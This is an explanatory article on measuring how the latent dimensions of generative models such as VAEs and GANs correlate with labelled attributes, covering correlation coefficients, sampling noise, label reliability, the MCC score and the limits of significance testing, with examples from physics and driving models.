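# Checking whether the latent dimensions of a generative model track labelled attributes, and what correlation can show

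## Latent dimensions, labelled attributes and what alignment means

A generative model learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs or sentences, to produce new ones of the same kind. Many of these models represent each example as a short list of numbers, called the latent vector. Each position in the list is a latent dimension. The model of galaxy images in *From Images to Physics* (2025) has 32 latent dimensions, and nobody decided beforehand what each should stand for. To find out, researchers calculate how closely each dimension follows each property they have already measured or labelled, such as a galaxy's distance or the rate at which it forms stars. They treat the result as evidence of what the model has learned.

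A labelled property used for this purpose is called an attribute. The literature also calls it a ground-truth factor when a simulator produced the examples and set the property itself. The calculation usually produces a correlation table with one row per latent dimension and one column per attribute. Researchers say that a dimension and an attribute are aligned when they rise and fall together. Engineers and physicists have made these comparisons for models of motorway lane changes, airflow around wings and a quantum simulator. Researchers also run the check on generative adversarial networks (GANs, which turn random vectors into images), the internal features of language models, and world models, which predict how an environment will change.

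### How a variational autoencoder works

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), a frequent subject of these analyses. It consists of two neural networks that train together. The encoder takes an example and returns two numbers for every latent dimension j: a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. Together they describe a bell curve, called the posterior, over the values that the dimension might take for this example. Its centre μⱼ is the posterior mean and σⱼ² is the posterior variance. The model then draws a value from the curve,

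zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼ εⱼ,

where εⱼ is fresh random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder takes the vector of drawn values and produces an output, which should resemble the original example.

*Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, 2026) examines a lane-change model trained on about 44,600 manoeuvres from German highways. Each manoeuvre is a series of 100 time steps with three values per step. The encoder reduces those 300 numbers to ten, and the decoder rebuilds the manoeuvre from the ten.

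Training adjusts both networks to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible. In the usual case, with a standard bell curve as the prior, it is

loss = reconstruction error + ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²).

The reconstruction error measures how far the output lies from the input. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior departs from the prior, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on every dimension. If the encoder returns μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every example, the dimension carries no information and adds nothing to the loss. If it places one example precisely, at μ = 1.5 with σ = 0.2, the dimension adds about 2.25. Training therefore keeps information in a dimension only if that information lowers the reconstruction error by more than it raises the divergence, and a VAE with more dimensions than it needs may leave some unused.

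The posterior mean is the natural value to record for each example in a correlation analysis, because a random draw adds noise. But practice varies. VADER, a model of planet-forming disks described in *Inferring Planet and Disk Parameters from Protoplanetary Disk Images* (Mahmud, Auddy and colleagues, 2025), passes random draws from its 32 dimensions to the networks that estimate planet masses.

### Why the coordinates carry no names

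This loss includes no attributes. Training favours coordinates from which the decoder can rebuild the input at a low loss, and any meaning they acquire is a by-product. Swapping dimensions 3 and 7 throughout both networks, or reversing the sign of one of them, leaves the loss unchanged, so a dimension's number and sign are arbitrary results of one training run. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces*, warns users of VAEs in the physical sciences that the coordinates "are not automatically physical variables". Pham Van, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of Generative Adversarial Networks using Supervised Learning*, make the same point about GANs, that the latent space has no meaning of its own and gets its structure from the generator.

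According to *Learning Minimal Representations of Many-Body Physics from Snapshots of a Quantum Simulator* (2025), when a few hidden quantities govern the data, the dimensions that a VAE uses tend to correspond to those quantities. The paper's VAE learned coordinates that correlate strongly with the control parameters of the physical model, although its loss included an extra term that pushes the dimensions towards independence.

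Experiments on airflow support about half of this. Tognaccini, Saetta and Iaccarino (2026), in *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, trained plain autoencoders, which have an encoder and a decoder but no sampling and no prior, on 55 pressure profiles of thin airfoils. The angle at which the airfoil meets the air and its camber, or curvature, determine each profile. In each of the four trainings they report, a linear regression on the two latent dimensions recovered both quantities almost perfectly, but the axes were rotated, mirrored or stretched differently each time. The model had therefore captured both quantities without reserving one axis for each. Kalinin notes that the posterior of a VAE can turn the structure of the data towards the axes, but that this alone does not separate the physical factors. One therefore has to measure whether dimension 5 follows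 speed.

Designers sometimes assign a meaning to a dimension in advance. In the lane-change model, an additional loss term tied the dimension z₀ to the labelled type of manoeuvre. A high correlation between z₀ and manoeuvre type therefore confirms that the training worked, but does not show what the model would learn without labels. Anyone judging a correlation table should check early whether training used labels.

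### Correlation and shared variance

The standard measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient r. For a latent dimension z and an attribute a,

r = cov(z, a) / (s_z s_a),

where s_z and s_a are the two standard deviations and the covariance cov(z, a) is the average, over all examples, of the product of the two deviations from their means. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. It reaches either end only if the points lie exactly on a sloping straight line, and it is 0 if no straight line predicts the attribute better than its average does. Since the sign of a latent dimension is arbitrary, many tables print only the absolute value, as Pham, Ladjal and Newson (2020) do in *PCAAE*. Other coefficients also catch curved relations.

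The square of r is easier to interpret because it is the fraction of the attribute's variance that the best straight-line prediction from the dimension accounts for. At a correlation of 0.5, the line accounts for 25 per cent of the variance, and the other 75 per cent has no linear connection with the dimension. If galaxy sizes in an image collection have a standard deviation of 10 pixels, a dimension that correlates with size at 0.5 predicts it with a typical error of 8.7 pixels (10 × √0.75), so calling the correlation "moderate" makes it sound better than it is. At r = 0.97 the error falls to 2.4 pixels.

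A regression can also predict the attribute from all the latent dimensions at once. The joint R² is the share of the attribute's variance that this regression predicts on held-out examples. It can be high even when every r in the column is modest.

### Four relations between dimensions and attributes

Pham and colleagues provide a small table in which all the basic patterns turn up. They took a GAN that generates celebrity faces from 512 random inputs and trained several small autoencoders to compress variations in those inputs to five dimensions. Classifiers then labelled the generated faces by hair colour, head pose and gender. One of the autoencoders was a β-TCVAE, a VAE variant that penalises statistical dependence between dimensions. Its absolute correlations were these:

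| Latent dimension | Hair colour | Head pose | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Head pose correlates mainly with one dimension. Its correlation is 0.80 with dimension 1 and at most 0.26 with any other, although dimension 1 is also somewhat related to hair colour. The separation was clearer in the same work's test on simple images of ellipses. The autoencoder proposed in that work, which adds its dimensions one at a time and penalises correlation between them, produced one dimension that correlated with the area of the ellipse at 0.97, while the other two correlated with it at 0.03 or below.

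A single attribute can also spread over several dimensions, which is called a distributed encoding. On the ellipses, the dimensions of an ordinary autoencoder had correlations with area of 0.51, 0.00 and 0.64, so two of them each carried part of the attribute. Single correlations badly understate this kind of encoding. In the lane-change model, the best single dimension accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in a vehicle's final position across the road, and all ten together account for 96 per cent. VADER's networks predict planet masses with an R² above 0.9 from its 32 dimensions jointly, but that figure does not show how the information is divided among them.

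Dimension 4 in the table shows the reverse case, where one dimension corresponds to several attributes. It correlates at 0.53 with both hair colour and gender, and Pham and colleagues observed that moving along it changed both in the generated faces. Such sharing need not be a defect. In the lane-change model, z₅ follows a vehicle's speed at both the start and end of the manoeuvre, with r² around 0.75 for each. The two speeds are likely to be close in most lane changes, so a single coordinate can summarise both efficiently.

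Dimension 3 is almost uncorrelated with all three attributes. It may be idle, it may track something the table has no column for, or its relation to an attribute may be nonlinear. Pham and colleagues mention that the last dimension of their face model was mildly correlated with skin tone, which was not among the labelled attributes. Mammen and colleagues predicted the durations of the phases of a lane change from all ten latent dimensions. A linear regression reached an R² of at most 0.11, whereas a small neural network reached between 0.46 and 0.66, so the latent vector contained information about the durations that r does not measure.

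*Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) calls a representation modular if each dimension carries information about at most one attribute. A representation is compact if each attribute is encoded in a single dimension or very few. The review *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) points out that if a model has exactly as many dimensions as attributes and represents every attribute, perfect modularity guarantees perfect compactness. Compactness does not guarantee modularity, because two attributes can share one dimension while another dimension encodes none. Both papers prioritise modularity. The review argues that requiring one dimension per attribute makes sense only if the attribute is itself one-dimensional, which is often impossible to establish outside simulators. Hair colour, for example, is hard to place on a single scale.

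### Three claims that correlation tables are used to support

The weakest conclusion a researcher can draw from a high entry in the table is that the dimension varies with the attribute, meaning that high values of one tend to go with high (or low) values of the other. The table is direct evidence for this, but the researcher still has to rule out chance, and the conclusion covers only the examples used to compute the table.

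Papers often go on to make the much stronger claim that the model *encodes* the attribute itself, rather than something correlated with it. Suppose that size and brightness correlate at 0.5 in a set of galaxies. A dimension that records brightness perfectly and nothing else will also correlate with size at 0.5. Tognaccini and colleagues faced this problem when they trained autoencoders on airfoils at angles of attack of up to 30 degrees, where the flow separates from the wing. The two latent dimensions jointly predicted drag with an R² between 0.86 and 0.90, but they predicted the angle of attack slightly better, and drag depends heavily on the angle. They concede that part of the latent space's correlation with drag may come from the angle.

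In another of their experiments, the accompanying quantity was arguably the better description of what the latent dimension encoded. They gave an autoencoder with a single latent dimension the pressure fields around one airfoil at every whole angle from 0 to 90 degrees. Only the angle varied, but when the latent values were plotted against it, they followed the curve of the lowest pressure in the flow. Because that pressure changes steadily with the angle, the latent values would have correlated strongly with either quantity. A researcher who had labelled only the angle, the obvious candidate, would have had no reason to look further.

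A separate claim is that the model *uses* the dimension to produce the attribute. The table doesn't show whether this is true, because it is calculated from the encoder's latent values and the labels, without the decoder. Mammen and colleagues note that a high R² is compatible with a decoder that ignores the information. The direct test is an intervention, which sets a dimension to a chosen value and measures how the output changes. *From Images to Physics* does part of this. For each physical quantity, it selects the three dimensions with the largest regression coefficients, shifts them and decodes the result. When the shift is towards greater distance, the galaxy in the picture shrinks.

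A latent direction can control an attribute without isolating it. Pham Van and colleagues fitted a linear map between the 512 inputs of a face-generating GAN and 40 facial attributes, then moved the input for one generated image of a man along the direction for "young". A classifier's score for youth rose from 0.61 to 0.99, so the direction controlled apparent age. But the score for "male" fell from above 0.99 to almost zero, and the score for heavy make-up rose. The direction also changed much else that accompanies youth in photographs of celebrities.

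## Computing the correlations between dimensions and attributes

Filling in a correlation table involves several decisions that papers often leave unstated. For the same model and attribute, one defensible set of decisions can produce a correlation of 0.9 and another can produce 0.5.

### Posterior means and random draws

For each example, a VAE offers two candidate values on every dimension: the posterior mean μ and a random draw z = μ + σε. A short calculation gives the exact effect of choosing the draw. The noise ε has nothing to do with the example, so it is independent of the attribute a and leaves the covariance where it was:

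cov(z, a) = cov(μ, a).

It does widen the spread of the latent values. Across all examples,

Var(z) = Var(μ) + σ²,

where σ² now means the posterior variance averaged over the examples. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

r(z, a) = r(μ, a) × √[Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + σ²)].

The factor under the root is the share of the dimension's variance that comes from the examples rather than the noise. If a dimension has Var(μ) = 0.96 and σ² = 0.04, sampling lowers its correlations by only 2 per cent. If both variances are 0.5, a correlation of 0.70 drops to 0.49.

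Sampling shrinks all the entries in one row of the table by the same factor, so it does not change which attribute a given dimension correlates with most strongly, but it can change which dimension correlates most strongly with a given attribute. Suppose that the posterior means of two dimensions correlate with galaxy size at 0.62 and 0.55. If the first dimension has Var(μ) = 0.3 and σ² = 0.7, and the second has Var(μ) = 0.95 and σ² = 0.05, the order reverses, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.54 for the random draws.

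The posterior mean is therefore the better default, but correlations computed from draws measure how much of the attribute remains in the values the decoder receives during training. A researcher who has only draws can average several per example. Averaging ten divides σ² by ten, which raises the factor from 0.71 to 0.95 in the equal-variance case.

Bonheme and Grzes (2021) conclude in *Be More Active!* that posterior means remain a good choice, but that it may help to remove the passive dimensions first. Passive dimensions stay close to the prior whatever the input, while active ones carry information to the decoder. Locatello and colleagues had reported in 2019 that dimensions correlate more strongly with each other (not with attributes) in the means than in draws from the posterior, which might seem a reason to prefer the draws when looking for one attribute per dimension. Bonheme and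 Grzes traced this difference to the passive dimensions. In trained VAEs from a public library, the passive dimensions correlated highly with other dimensions in the means and not at all in the draws, while the active dimensions were equally well separated in both.

### Dimensions that barely vary

Passive dimensions cause trouble because r divides by the standard deviation and so ignores scale. For example, if the encoder returns μ = 0.003 × brightness on one dimension, with brightness standardised to a standard deviation of 1, the posterior mean correlates with brightness at exactly 1, and the dimension would look like the best in the model in a correlation table. Yet the decoder receives that signal under noise with a standard deviation close to 1, more than three hundred times larger, and can make practically no use of it. The loss barely penalises the signal either, since it adds less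 than 0.00001 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The usual safeguard is to calculate, for each dimension, how much the posterior mean varies across the examples:

activity of dimension j = Var(μⱼ).

By convention, a dimension counts as active if this variance exceeds 0.01. Shi (2026), in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, uses this rule and credits it to the work that introduced the importance-weighted autoencoder, a VAE variant.

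The sampling formula shows that a dimension can pass the threshold and still be close to useless. In a dimension whose values match the prior overall, Var(μ) and σ² add up to about 1. At the threshold, Var(μ) is 0.01 and σ² is 0.99, so the factor is √0.01 = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.60 in the posterior means becomes 0.06 in the draws. The divergence term in the loss implies that such a dimension carries at most 0.007 bits about each example.

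Shi makes a similar complaint about counting active dimensions. The experiments used dSprites, a public collection of more than 700,000 simple drawings of a square, an ellipse or a heart at different scales, orientations and positions. In an ordinary VAE with ten latent dimensions, six passed the test. One of the six had an activity of 0.15, while the other five averaged about 1.4. All six count equally, so Shi bases comparisons between models on the summed activity. The simplest remedy for a correlation table is to add a column for each dimension's activity, so that a reader can discount a high correlation in a dimension with a variance of 0.02.

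The 0.01 figure makes sense only for a VAE whose prior has a standard deviation of 1. In a plain autoencoder, such as those Tognaccini and colleagues trained on airfoils, nothing sets the scale of the latent dimensions. One could multiply a dimension by 100 and divide the decoder's first-layer weights for that dimension by 100 without changing the output. For those models, a researcher has to compare a dimension's spread with that of the others or measure its effect on the output.

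### Where the labels come from

Each correlation also depends on the labels, which can be flawed. Labels set by a simulator are exact, but the example may not show what they record. In dSprites, the orientation label takes 40 values between 0 and 2π, yet a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so identical pictures can have different labels. Shi attributes the weak correlation between orientation and every latent dimension to this. No encoder could do much better, so the weak correlation is not evidence of a poor model.

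Outside simulators, researchers have to measure attributes, and a correlation shows more when those measurements don't come from the data the encoder receives. Zhang, Benito and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal data-driven microstructure characterization*, studied a pellet of partly reduced iron ore under an electron microscope. At each of about 130,000 points, the instrument recorded a diffraction pattern, an image whose bands depend on the crystal underneath. The team trained a VAE with 512 latent dimensions on these patterns, then correlated the dimensions with three attributes. Two of them, the local concentrations of iron and oxygen, came from a separate X-ray detector, so a correlation with either links the latent space to something outside the encoder's input. The third, band contrast, is a measure of the pattern's quality that software calculates from the pattern itself, so a correlation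 with it shows only that the encoder kept a property of the image it was given.

For properties such as the sentiment of a sentence or the attractiveness of a design, the labels come from people, who disagree with each other and with themselves. Suppose that the recorded label is the true attribute plus an error, a* = a + e, and that the error is independent of both the attribute and the latent values. The reliability of the label is the share of its variance that belongs to the true attribute:

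ρ = Var(a) / [Var(a) + Var(e)].

The calculation then runs as it did for sampling. The error leaves the covariance alone and inflates the label's standard deviation, so

r(z, a*) = r(z, a) × √ρ.

The correlation between a dimension and the true attribute, r(z, a), cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation with the label cannot exceed √ρ, where ρ is the label's reliability. With a reliability of 0.64, even a dimension that tracks the attribute perfectly would have an observed correlation of only 0.8. An observed correlation of 0.5 with such a label corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 with the true attribute.

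Noise in the latent values and noise in the labels both reduce the measured correlation, and their effects multiply. Suppose a dimension's posterior mean has a correlation of 0.9 with the true attribute. If the researcher instead correlates random draws with equal signal and noise variance against labels of reliability 0.64, the measured correlation will be 0.9 × 0.71 × 0.8 = 0.51.

Reliability is easy to estimate when two people rate the same examples independently, because under the same assumptions the correlation between their ratings equals ρ. Averaging k ratings raises the reliability to kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]. For ρ = 0.64, a second rating raises the reliability to 0.78 and the ceiling on the correlation to 0.88. Six ratings raise the ceiling to 0.96.

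All this depends on the errors being independent. In *Structural Equation–VAE*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated tables of data in which each hidden factor had six noisy indicators, like six items on a questionnaire, and added a disturbance that affected all the indicators at once. They had set the factors themselves, so they could compare the latent dimensions with the true values. Someone with a real questionnaire would have only the indicators. Averaging them would cancel the errors peculiar to each but not the common disturbance, which would also make the indicators agree with each other more than they agree with the factor.

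Label errors can also raise a correlation. If software measures galaxy sizes on blurred images and the encoder sees the same blur, a latent dimension may follow the measured size more closely than the true one. The same can happen when a classifier supplies the labels, as in the face experiments by Pham and colleagues, because the classifier and the encoder may respond to the same misleading pixels. The √ρ ceiling does not apply in these cases, and dividing by it would inflate the correlation further.

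The choice of examples also affects the correlation. In the iron-ore study, Zhang and colleagues excluded the tenth of the patterns with the lowest band contrast, because they came from pores and contained mostly noise. That is sensible, but it narrows the range of band contrast, which they later correlated with the dimensions. In bell-shaped data, cutting off the lowest tenth of an attribute lowers a correlation from 0.50 to 0.44. Two papers that filter their data differently can therefore report different correlations for equally good models.

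### Which coefficient to use

Pearson's r measures how linear a relation is, so it understates relations that are perfect but curved. If the natural logarithms of galaxy sizes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a dimension that exactly equals the logarithm of size has a correlation of only 0.76 with size itself. A few extreme examples can also raise or lower r considerably.

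Spearman's coefficient replaces every value by its rank and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. Any relation that always rises, however curved, scores 1, and an outlier counts only as the highest rank. Kendall's τ compares examples two at a time. It is the share of pairs that the dimension and the attribute put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It reacts to the same features of the data as Spearman's coefficient but gives smaller numbers, which matters when one compares papers. For a normally distributed attribute:

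| Relation | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent value equals the cube of the attribute | 0.77 | 1 | 1 |
| Latent value equals the square of the attribute (average 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both normally distributed, with a moderate linear relation | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

The middle row shows a kind of relationship that none of the three coefficients detects. A dimension might encode how far a galaxy's size is from the average but not whether it is above or below, so that both very small and very large galaxies get high values. All three coefficients would then be zero, even though the dimension contains a good deal of information about size.

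Distance correlation catches such relations. It takes the distance between every pair of examples, once on the latent dimension and once on the attribute, then centres the two tables of distances and correlates them. With unlimited data, the result is zero only if the two variables are independent. In a finite sample it is above zero even for unrelated variables, so it needs a null baseline. It also requires a lot of computation, since 10,000 examples make about 50 million pairs.

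Mutual information also vanishes only under independence. It is the average of

ln [p(z, a) / (p(z) p(a))]

over the examples, where p(z, a) is the joint density and p(z) and p(a) are the separate ones. For normally distributed variables it equals −½ ln(1 − r²), so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 0.14 nats, or 0.21 bits. It has no fixed upper limit for continuous variables, and one has to estimate the densities, usually with a histogram whose bin width affects the answer.

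Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested, without training any models, how scores built on these coefficients behave. When a trained model scores badly, it is hard to tell whether the training failed or the score is at fault. They instead drew random values for a set of hidden factors, usually five factors and 1,000 examples, and computed the "latent values" from them with formulas that served as artificial encoders. One formula only rescaled each factor, another applied a smooth curve to each, and another mixed all of them together. Because they knew exactly what each encoder did, they could attribute any misleading result to the score itself.

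As the nonlinear distortion of the factors increased, a score based on Spearman's coefficient did not change, as it should not. A score based on mutual information fell short of 1 even for an encoder that only rescaled independent factors. This is one reason not to replace Pearson's r with mutual information everywhere, even though mutual information detects more kinds of dependence.

Joshi and colleagues sensibly suggest choosing the coefficient that matches the changes of scale the researcher is willing to accept. If a dimension counts as "size" only when it is size in other units, Pearson's r is right. If the logarithm or square root of size would do just as well, a rank coefficient is right. Computing both takes almost no effort, and a large gap between them is a reason to plot the points. Distance correlation or mutual information is then most useful for dimensions that seem unrelated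 to any attribute.

In the iron-ore study, Zhang and colleagues computed Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients for all 512 dimensions. On all three measures, dimensions 1 and 235 correlated most strongly with the element concentrations, and dimension 40 with band contrast. This agreement makes it unlikely that a few extreme patterns produced the ranking or that a strongly curved relationship distorted it. It is little evidence of how strong the relationships are, because Zhang and colleagues publish the ranking without the coefficients and describe the correlations as qualitative and specific to the dataset. They also ran an F-test for each dimension and selected the same ones. This adds no independent support, because for a single predictor F equals r²(n − 2)/(1 − r²), where n is the number of examples, so it always ranks dimensions exactly as the absolute value of Pearson's r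 does.

Each coefficient here compares the attribute with one dimension at a time, so it can miss an attribute that depends on two dimensions jointly. Suppose two dimensions are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the attribute is their product. The two together determine the attribute, but each alone is independent of it, so even the distance correlation and mutual information between either dimension and the attribute are zero.

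### Categories and angles

Shape in dSprites is coded 1 for square, 2 for ellipse and 3 for heart. The order is arbitrary, but computing a correlation means treating the codes as quantities. If a dimension is +1 for ellipses and −1 for the other two shapes, and all three are equally common, its correlation with the shape code is exactly 0. Renumbering the shapes so that the ellipse comes last raises the correlation to 0.87, although neither the model nor the pictures have changed.

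The remedy is to give each category its own column, with 1 for examples in it and 0 for the rest. Another option is the correlation ratio, which is the share of the dimension's variance that lies between the category averages. In this example, the ratio is 1 however the categories are numbered. It also handles cases like one in Shi's experiments, where a single dimension captured both shape and scale. Three shapes at six scales make 18 combinations, and the histogram of that dimension had many separate peaks.

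The correlation between a dimension with a bell-shaped distribution and a two-valued label cannot reach 1. If the label splits the dimension perfectly at the middle, r is 0.80, the highest value possible for a label with equal halves. If only one example in ten belongs to the category, the maximum is below 0.6. Pham and colleagues' correlation of 0.53 between a latent dimension and gender therefore looks rather stronger against a maximum of about 0.8 than against 1.

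Angles have a different problem, because 0 and 2π are the same direction but sit at opposite ends of the scale. Suppose a model represents an object's orientation θ perfectly with two dimensions, sin θ and cos θ. If θ is spread evenly from 0 to 2π, its absolute correlations with the two dimensions are 0.78 and 0. Measuring the angle from a starting point a quarter turn away swaps these values, so the dimension that appears to track orientation in the table depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

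For an angle θ, it is better to correlate each dimension with sin θ and cos θ separately. When the angles are evenly spread, the two squared correlations add up to the share of the dimension's variance that sin θ and cos θ explain together. For symmetrical objects, the angle has to be multiplied first. Ellipses repeat after half a turn, so they need sin 2θ and cos 2θ, as do galaxies seen as ellipses. Squares need sin 4θ and cos 4θ.

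### Pairing dimensions with attributes

With 32 dimensions and five attributes the table has 160 entries, and most papers reduce them to a single number. The reduction requires a decision about which dimension to hold responsible for which attribute. This invented table of absolute correlations for galaxy images shows what is at stake:

| Latent dimension | Size | Elongation | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
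| z1 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| z2 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| z3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| z4 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The simplest summary is the average of the highest entries in each column, (0.62 + 0.90 + 0.58) / 3 = 0.70. But z1 has the highest entry for both size and brightness. This average could be high even if one dimension followed every attribute and the rest were noise.

To prevent this, one can insist that each attribute gets a dimension of its own. An obvious way to do so is to take the largest entry in the table, cross out its row and column, and repeat. That pairs elongation with z3 (0.90) and then size with z1 (0.62). Brightness has to make do with z2 at 0.20, and the average is only 0.57. Pairing size with z2 and brightness with z1 is much better: (0.55 + 0.90 + 0.58) / 3 = 0.68. No other one-to-one pairing gives a higher average. This best average is the mean correlation coefficient,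 or MCC:

MCC = (1/d) × max over pairings π of Σᵢ |r(aᵢ, z_π(i))|,

where d is the number of attributes and π(i) is the dimension paired with attribute i.

A small table allows one to try every pairing, and there are 24 here. With 32 dimensions and five attributes there are already 24 million. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best one without trying them all. It relies on the fact that adding a constant to a whole row or column does not change which complete pairing is best, provided that every row and column takes part. (If there are more dimensions than attributes, one adds dummy columns of zeros.)

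In the example, an entry's shortfall is the difference between it and the largest entry in its column. The shortfalls of z1 and z2 are 0 and 0.07 for size, and 0 and 0.38 for brightness. For elongation, z3 has a shortfall of 0. Size and brightness conflict because both have their only zero at z1. Adding 0.07 to every shortfall in the row of z1, then subtracting 0.07 from the columns for size and brightness, gives size a second zero at z2 and keeps the zero for brightness at z1. Size can now be paired with z2, brightness with z1 and elongation with z3. This pairing totals 0.07 less than the column maxima, or 2.10 − 0.07 = 2.03, for an average of 0.68. The full algorithm repeats such adjustments until every attribute has a zero of its own.

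The MCC of 0.68 includes only the paired correlations, so it does not show that z1 and z2 both correlate substantially with size, or that z1 follows two attributes almost equally. It also leaves out z4. The table alone is not enough to determine what z4 does, but z4's variance can help. If the variance is 0.002, z4 is probably idle, and if it is 0.9, z4 is probably encoding something that nobody labelled.

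Shi instead adds up the two highest correlations for each attribute, because some attributes spread over two dimensions. For the table above, this sum divided by its maximum of 6 is 0.50. However, an encoder that puts each of several independent attributes perfectly on its own dimension reaches only half the maximum, since the second-highest correlation for every attribute is zero. To score 1, it would have to encode every attribute on two dimensions. On the five dSprites attributes, a perfect one-to-one code would score about 5 out of 10, so the scores of 3.6 to 4.1 for Shi's models are better than they look.

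### What papers mean by MCC

Joshi and colleagues also counted how often researchers rely on the MCC. They searched a database for papers published from 2020 to 2025 at the main machine-learning venues on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, two fields that try to recover hidden variables from data. Of the 62 papers they found, 25 relied on the MCC, more than on any other score. Nine relied on R² and two on DCI, a score based on how much a fitted predictor depends on each dimension. Several used no standard score. The search did not cover applied work such as the galaxy and lane-change models, where papers often print the whole correlation table or a picture of it.

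Two papers that report an MCC may have computed it differently. (In work on classifiers, MCC usually means the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is unrelated.) It may use Pearson or Spearman correlations, and Joshi and colleagues include a third version with a coefficient meant to detect curved relations by applying random nonlinear functions to both variables. The divisor can also vary. Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, use absolute Pearson correlations, allow more latent dimensions than attributes, and divide by the number of attributes.

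If a model has fewer dimensions than there are attributes, some attributes have no matching dimension, and the MCC depends heavily on whether the average counts them. Joshi and colleagues built encoders that copied some of ten independent factors perfectly and dropped the others. Their MCC averages over the matched pairs only, so it stayed at 1.0 even when the encoder kept a single factor. Dividing by all ten factors would have given 0.1 in that case. Readers therefore need to know how many attributes an MCC averages over.

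The opposite error occurs when a model spreads an attribute over several dimensions. In another of their constructions, each factor appeared only as a sine on one dimension and a cosine on another. The two dimensions together determine the factor completely, yet the Pearson version of the MCC was about 0.85 because it matches each factor to only one dimension. With ten dimensions per factor, it fell to about 0.65, although no information had been lost.

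Trained models show similar gaps. Sandilya and colleagues learned coordinates from videos of simulated falling objects and compared them with the six true quantities, three positions and three velocities. The variant that recovered these best had an MCC of 0.70, while a nonlinear regression on all the learned coordinates together explained 99.9 per cent of the variance. They take this to mean that the coordinates contain the state but don't match it one to one. Nonlinearity may also contribute to the gap, because their theory guarantees recovery of each quantity only up to an invertible transformation, which may be curved, and a curved relationship lowers Pearson's r. Spearman's correlation would separate the two explanations, since it would stay at 1 for a coordinate that was a curved function of one quantity and fall for one that mixed several.

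The encoders constructed by Joshi and colleagues contain no random sampling and no categorical factors, so they do not show how the MCC behaves for draws from a VAE or for labels such as shape. One encoder does ignore the data and return random numbers, and its MCC is above zero because the matching selects the largest correlations that arise by chance.

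## Testing whether a correlation is larger than chance

Two unrelated lists of numbers almost never have a correlation of exactly zero in a finite sample, so judging a correlation table requires knowing how large its entries would be by chance alone. Papers usually report a p-value, which is the probability of getting a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one if the dimension and the attribute were unrelated. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

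For Pearson's r, the p-value comes from

t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²),

where n is the number of independent samples. The further t lies from zero, the smaller the p-value. Since t grows with both r and √n, a tiny p-value can come from a strong relation or from a large sample. These are the weakest correlations that reach p = 0.05:

| Independent samples | Smallest significant \|r\| | Share of variance |
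|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.24 | 5.5% |
| 700 | 0.07 | 0.55% |
| 10,500 | 0.02 | 0.04% |

With 10,500 samples, a dimension can therefore be "significantly correlated" with an attribute while accounting for only 0.04% of the attribute's variance. The review *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* lists inflating the sample size as p-hacking, which it defines as taking inappropriate steps, deliberately or innocently, that make a result significant.

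### The p-values reported for VADER

Mahmud and colleagues correlated each of the 32 latent dimensions of VADER, their model of planet-forming disks, with properties of the disks in the test images, but published the p-values instead of the coefficients. Their plots cover four properties: the number of planets, the mass of the innermost planet, the viscosity (a measure of turbulence) and the Stokes number, which describes how loosely the dust is tied to the gas. A line at 0.05 separates the dimensions that count as correlated from the rest. They conclude that distinct dimensions "strongly encode" features of the images.

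For a fifth property, the ratio of dust to gas, they name the dimension that captures it most directly, number 20, and give its p-value as 5 × 10⁻¹². One can work backwards from this to r. On a normal curve, a two-sided probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² corresponds to 6.9 standard deviations from the centre. The standard deviation of r for unrelated variables is about 1/√n, so

|r| ≈ 6.9 / √n.

With 10,500 test images, the p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.067, so dimension 20 accounts for less than half a per cent of the variance in the dust-to-gas ratio. The correlation is too weak for the p-value to be good evidence that this one dimension encodes the ratio. The full latent vector contains much more information about the ratio, since a network given all 32 dimensions picks the correct one of three possible ratios for 95.5 per cent of the test images.

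### Images from the same simulation

This conversion assumes that the 10,500 images are independent, but they are not. The team ran 700 simulations and rendered each one at five tilts, six rotations and five sideways shifts, which made 150 images per simulation and 105,000 in total. All 150 images of a simulation have the same dust-to-gas ratio.

They divided the data after making these versions, with 80 per cent of the images for training and 10 per cent each for validation and testing. If they assigned the images at random, the test set holds about 15 images from each of the 700 simulations, and the training set holds about 120 from each. The network could then partly be recognising simulations whose labels it learned in training, so its accuracy on a new disk may be lower than 95.5 per cent. Holding out whole simulations would have tested it on 70 disks absent from the training set.

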